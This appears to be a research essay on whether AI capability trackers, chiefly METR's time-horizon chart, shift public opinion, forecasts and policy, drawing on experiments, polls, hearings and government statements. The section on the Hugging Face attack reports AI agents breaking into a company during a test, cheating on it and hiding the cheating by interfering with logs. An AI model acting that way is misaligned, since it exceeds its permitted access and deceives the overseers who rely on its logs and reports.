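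The German advisers became more open to AI after learning how much of their staff's work it could do, while the British and American managers became less open to it. A chart of rising AI capabilities could prompt either reaction, depending on whether the reader sees an opportunity or a threat.

### Arguments and headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained much greater. This is some evidence that capability charts would not distract the public from harms such as fraud or bias, although a headline about extinction is a much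 blunter message than a chart.

Detailed arguments seem to change people's estimates of AI risk only slightly. Two researchers who had compiled arguments for AI risk informally polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

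Participants rated a dummy argument, that AI would contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. A tracker experiment should therefore judge its chart by how much people's answers change rather than how convincing they say it is. It should also use one answer format throughout, because the poll got different results depending on whether people answered with a slider, a text box or buttons.

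The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' risk estimates. One reader of the results suggested this was because it told participants that experts put the risk at around 5%, when the participants' own average was 24%. If so, accurate information reassured them. A tracker could also reassure people who overestimate AI's current capabilities.

Larger shifts came from an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 who attended, who completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate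 of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose by only 6 points, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Among 15 people who knew little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

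These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and 93% agreed beforehand that preventing it should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. The study had no control group or later follow-up, and the speaker co-wrote it. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little. An hour of live discussion can probably change the minds of newcomers who want to listen, but the result is weak evidence of how a chart would affect somebody scrolling past it.

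### Why support for policy is harder to move

The largest of these experiments on policy ran in October and November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

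None of the statements significantly increased participants' willingness to act. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change that share, and the other two reduced it by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed.

A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups on policy. The American election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys. The smaller sample would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect at full strength, but would more likely than not have missed it at half strength. The effect therefore faded, but some of it may have remained.

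Information about a person's own work seems to affect policy views more reliably than general forecasts do. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, which changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. Like a tracker, the videos show what AI can already do. A tracker could let readers look up a task from their own job, although METR's tasks cover too few occupations for that.

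Menon and Zhang's average could also be near zero because opposite changes cancelled out. Arntz, Blesse and colleagues found that scientific information about automation reduced people's concerns, but moved their demand for policy in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

Many people already support regulation, so a chart of AI progress can increase that support only a little. Nearly three-quarters of US adults want slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits. The consultancy Engagious (2026) found that people backed six AI policies, including an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In a seven-country survey, by contrast, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk. This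 is a correlation, so making people more worried might not increase their support.

Beliefs about the speed of AI progress may also be the wrong ones to change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differ on how soon it will arrive.

### Why a chart may work differently from a forecast

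Readers can dismiss a forecast as hype, with good reason if they have heard several failed predictions about AI. They need less trust to accept a record of past results. Such a record can also correct false memories of what older models could do, which isn't the purpose of a forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the effects of information outlast those of political messages, so a chart might influence beliefs for longer than a speech.

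However, Menon and Zhang's texts told people what would happen to their jobs. A reader of METR's chart has to extend the curve, decide whether the trend will continue, and work out what a longer time horizon means for anyone's life. Mistakes or doubts at any of these steps will weaken the effect. The COVID-19 chart experiments also suggest a weaker effect on policy views, since changing the axis altered what people understood far more than which policies they supported. A tracker chart will therefore probably affect beliefs about past progress most, expectations less, and views on policy least.

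Time horizons may also encourage people to assume that the tasks humans find easy or hard are the same for AI. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people expected ChatGPT to struggle with the math problems that humans find hard, even though its performance was unrelated to human difficulty. They kept making this error after seeing many of its results. METR's chart measures AI progress in human working time, so a reader could easily conclude that an agent with a horizon of a working week can do anything that takes a person an hour. If the agent then failed at a simple task, the reader might think the whole chart was wrong.

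### Concern has risen without a chart

Experimenters have struggled to change opinions, but some polls show that Americans have become more concerned on their own. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* reports that between 2020 and 2026 the number who see significant risks in AI rose, while the number who stress its benefits trended downward. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% too slow. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed adults were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

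Other surveys show less change in public views. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views of AI and trends similar to those in its 2022 report. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulation.

Polls can't show why concern rose. People have used AI themselves, read about layoffs and heard about data centers being built nearby, and hardly any will have studied a tracker. But the rise fits poorly with the idea of normalization, which would lead us to expect concern to fall.

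People may have come to see AI's growing abilities as normal while worrying more about its effects. Research!America's statement about risk mentions job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse, and someone can fear all of these without noticing how much AI agents have improved. To test this, a poll would have to ask about both AI's abilities and its effects.

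## Finding out whether the charts change decision-makers' minds

Researchers can't easily sort senators and prime ministers into groups and show a chart to half of them. The evidence about powerful readers comes from official papers, testimony and recorded forecasts, and it is easy to make too much of it, because an official can print a chart without being influenced by it. A ladder with four rungs helps to keep the cases apart:

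1. **Someone cites the chart.** A footnote is enough to prove this.
2. **Someone understands it.** They describe correctly what it measures, or draw a conclusion that follows from it.
3. **It changes a stated belief.** They recorded what they thought before and after, and they name the chart as a reason.
4. **It changes a decision.** A law, a budget or an investment would have been different without it.

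The hardest effect to prove is that a chart changed a decision. The decision has to come after the chart, and no other event at about the same time should explain it equally well.

### One trend, two conclusions

In March 2025, a few days before publishing its time-horizon trend, METR submitted it to the US government, which was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reported that the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks within another five years. Going from 30 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 8.4 doublings, or 4.9 years at seven months per doubling.

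METR presented the trend as a reason to prepare for danger. It warned that systems with bad goals could do harm much faster than before, and that companies would want to remove people from the process because people are slow and expensive. It recommended that the government set standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, prepare to require reports on very large training runs, measure how far AI companies were automating their own research, and help those companies guard against theft.

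Ten months later, the White House used the same trend to make a different argument. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) contains 14 charts, of which eight draw on Epoch AI's data, one on METR's and one on the AI Index's. The council treats such figures as early signs of an effect that will show up in productivity statistics only later, much as market analysts use housing starts as a leading indicator.

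The council also understood METR's chart fairly well. On its own version, it states that the tasks are in software engineering, that the success rate is 50% and that task length is measured by how long a human engineer takes. In the text, it adds that the best agents could not yet carry out substantive projects alone. It handled the growth rate less well, quoting the seven-month doubling time from March 2025 beside a chart that runs to Claude Opus 4.5, although growth since 2024 had been about twice as fast.

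The council's conclusion is about national advantage. The council mostly leaves out the implications of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks people can. It then compares countries, ranks the United States first on most measures, and finishes with the administration's plans for "American AI dominance" through data centers, deregulation and exports.

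METR's curve shows only that agents are improving, which doesn't support either conclusion over the other. To reach its conclusion, METR has to add the premise that capable agents may have goals nobody intended, and the council has to add that the countries that embrace AI will grow fastest.

The paper also doesn't show that the data changed a decision, so the council stands on the second rung. The tax law, the Action Plan and the executive orders that the paper praises date from July and December 2025, before it was published. Officials could have seen METR's trend by then, but the council doesn't say that it influenced any of these policies. The council's summary of the Action Plan mentions none of METR's recommendations, though an economics paper has little reason to discuss the theft of AI models.

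### Forecasters who keep records

Ajeya Cotra's revision is the best-documented case of a changed belief. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra had already used METR's chart to make this forecast, extending the long-run trend and then raising the result because the recent pace might be faster.

Cotra's main stated reason for abandoning the forecast in March was METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, though Cotra didn't take the figure literally. Cotra also cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra had joined METR by then, and few officials know the chart as well.

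The evidence from a larger group is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Despite the title, the repeated question was about AI's importance in 2040, not the date of AGI. Panelists rated AI on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

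These averages combine increases and decreases. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute doesn't give a cause in its post, so the shift can't count as evidence that any chart changed forecasters' minds.

The panel also answered two questions about METR's 80% horizon. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20.

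| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original and best-known figure. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a forecast of about 7.5 hours. The experts either hadn't taken in the faster recent growth or expected it to stop.

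The experts' forecasts were nearly overtaken within weeks. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. By November the best models' 80% horizon was probably about 7 to 10 hours. Agents may therefore have reached the eight-hour mark more than three years before the experts' median date, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Even people who forecast AI for a research panel can know a trend and still predict slower progress than it implies.

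### What local officials thought before the charts

An early survey shows how much officials' views can change without a tracker. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 the same questions. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

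These changes are far too large to be sampling error. METR's time horizon didn't exist yet, and it is unlikely that many township supervisors were following Epoch AI's work on training compute. The obvious difference between the two years is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences.

The survey also found that 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they might have welcomed a clear chart. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since METR published its chart. A new round could ask officials roughly how long a task AI agents can do and where they got that estimate. Those who had seen a tracker would probably already be more interested in AI, so simply comparing them with the other officials would exaggerate the tracker's effect.

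### The attack on Hugging Face

Concern in Washington rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. The most obvious cause was an attack in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

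In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) called the breach a turning point in the history of AI and described an outside investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research as incomplete and limited in scope. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked the senators' questions to growing fears in Washington that AI programs could escape human control.

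Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal then wrote a letter explaining why Congress should vote on their bill for a federal program to assess AI systems. They wrote that recent attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Solender (2026), who obtained the letter, mentions a second trigger in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A week earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their own products threatened human existence. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley had used such warnings too.

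The stated cause of this belief is a set of incidents. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, likewise attributes Congress's focus on AI to autonomous cyberattacks (IAPP, 2026).

### What the witnesses told the Senate

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". If trend charts persuade politicians, this was a good place to use one, since METR's president, Chris Painter, was a witness. But Liu's account of the hearing doesn't mention a time horizon or a compute chart. Its figures from Painter are counts of agents and messages. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told the senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

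Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, showed no METR or Epoch AI chart in the five-minute talk printed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo argued from the Hugging Face attack and from the companies' plans to automate AI research, and gave a 50% chance that this automation would happen by the end of 2028. At the end, Kokotajlo brought up trends as a test of the companies' sincerity, saying that if Anthropic and OpenAI really slow down, their progress toward automated research will bend downward.

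Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did describe a trend, saying that capabilities were growing faster than the tools for monitoring them. But he too focused on the incidents, which he called "warning shots". Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

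Incidents don't fully explain lawmakers' concern about AI. In April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, members of a House subcommittee met to discuss AI and ended up voicing existential fears, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Solender reports that the September warnings revived bills that already existed, so some members had wanted regulation earlier. Trackers may have contributed to this earlier concern. They may also have influenced lawmakers in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced a closed session for September 16 with Cotra as one of three speakers, and the public can't check which charts the senators saw.

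Trends and incidents can also strengthen each other. An attack shows that agents can do harm, and a trend gives a reason to expect the next attack to be worse. Kokotajlo combined the two by comparing the swarm of about a thousand agents with swarms hundreds of times larger, which automated companies might run.

Researchers could partly separate the two by searching hearing transcripts, letters and speeches for references to METR, Epoch AI and their measures. Mentions of danger should have risen after METR's striking results in February and May 2026 if the charts were driving concern, or jumped when news of the attack reached Congress if the attack was the cause.

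Even the attack had not produced a law by the time of the hearing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The attack changed what some senators said and led to an inquiry and a hearing, and a chart should not be judged a failure for achieving less.

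### What moved the British government

In a House of Commons letter (2026) dated September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the minister for AI what the attack meant for Britain's safety rules and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain was changing its posture on AI (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His stated reasons were a letter from the AI Security Institute, conversations with worried AI companies, and a rise in attacks. Organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported evidence that AI had assisted an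 attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

Burnham chose a risk indicator rather than a measure of capability. As with other incident counts, a rise may only mean that victims have become better at noticing AI's role. But it needs no explanation, and it concerns harm to the people listening.

Measurements of AI progress did reach the prime minister by another route, the institute's letter. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the letter's evidence. For example, OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. That figure came from the company's own accounts, and government experts selected and explained it. Officials who never look at a public tracker may still learn about trends this way.

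Burnham's statement names several causes and is on at least the third rung. It also led to action of a kind, as the prime minister set out four principles for international talks, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summed up the central principle as humans always keeping control of AI systems.

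METR's work did lead directly to one decision in Parliament. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 because the committee needs evidence to judge the risks.

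Cause and effect are unusually clear here, because without METR's assessment there would have been nothing to request. However, the decision is a small one, and a long inspection of a single company prompted it. The exchange also shows that when politicians take a measurement seriously, they ask to see the data behind it, which an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may be unable to provide.

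### Investors and the chart as a target

Investors and AI companies seem to use METR's chart more than politicians do. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in the hope of keeping the curve rising. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that agents' performance on long tasks was the one exponential curve to bet on. They extended METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, to predict that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028 and a year's work by 2034.

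This citation and stated belief don't establish whether the chart changed where the money went. Venture capitalists were backing AI companies before METR published anything, and investors have an obvious motive to find a graph that justifies an investment they have already made. A convincing case would need records from before and after the chart's publication, such as an investment committee's minutes that give the time horizon as the reason for a change of plan.

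Because the chart may influence spending, some people in AI safety worry that it speeds up the progress it measures. They compare it with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and what people are allowed to believe, though it looked like a physical law. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted it as the normal rate of progress, feared falling behind, and invested enough to keep up. METR's line could work the same way if companies use it to judge how capable their next models must be to count as competitive.

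METR's chart can't have created the trend it shows or started the recent acceleration, though it may have helped to sustain both. METR published it in March 2025, when the line already covered six years of models and the faster growth had begun in 2024. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Moore could also act on his own prediction because he ran a chip company, whereas METR builds no models.

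A chart can become a target in two ways. A company might train its models on tasks like METR's, which would raise their measured time horizon more than their usefulness and make the series less accurate. Or the whole industry might spend more to keep up with the trend, which would leave the series accurate but bring the danger sooner. To detect the first effect, researchers could compare progress since March 2025 on tasks like METR's with progress on skills that no famous chart covers. Even a clear gap would not show that the chart was the cause, because companies also have commercial reasons to concentrate on programming.

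METR's researchers told the *New York Times* that they weren't rooting for any outcome and wanted to find out what was happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions. Their 2025 submission shows why timing matters, since standards and secure data centers take years to create and a government that waits until agents can do a month's work alone will start too late. Another reason to publish is that AI companies can test their own models and would know roughly where the trend was heading without METR, but most governments and almost all of the public would not.

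The counterargument is that equal access doesn't lead to equal use. An investor can act on a new time horizon within days, a legislature may need years, and most citizens can do little with it. On this view, a general measure of capability mainly helps people trying to increase it. The Council of Economic Advisers gives this view some support, since it used the trend to argue for going faster.

Some measures are harder to use in that way. For example, a company can improve its score on a test of how easily people can monitor its agents only by making the agents easier to monitor or by gaming the test. If AI companies competed over that score as they do over the time horizon, the competition would be useful.
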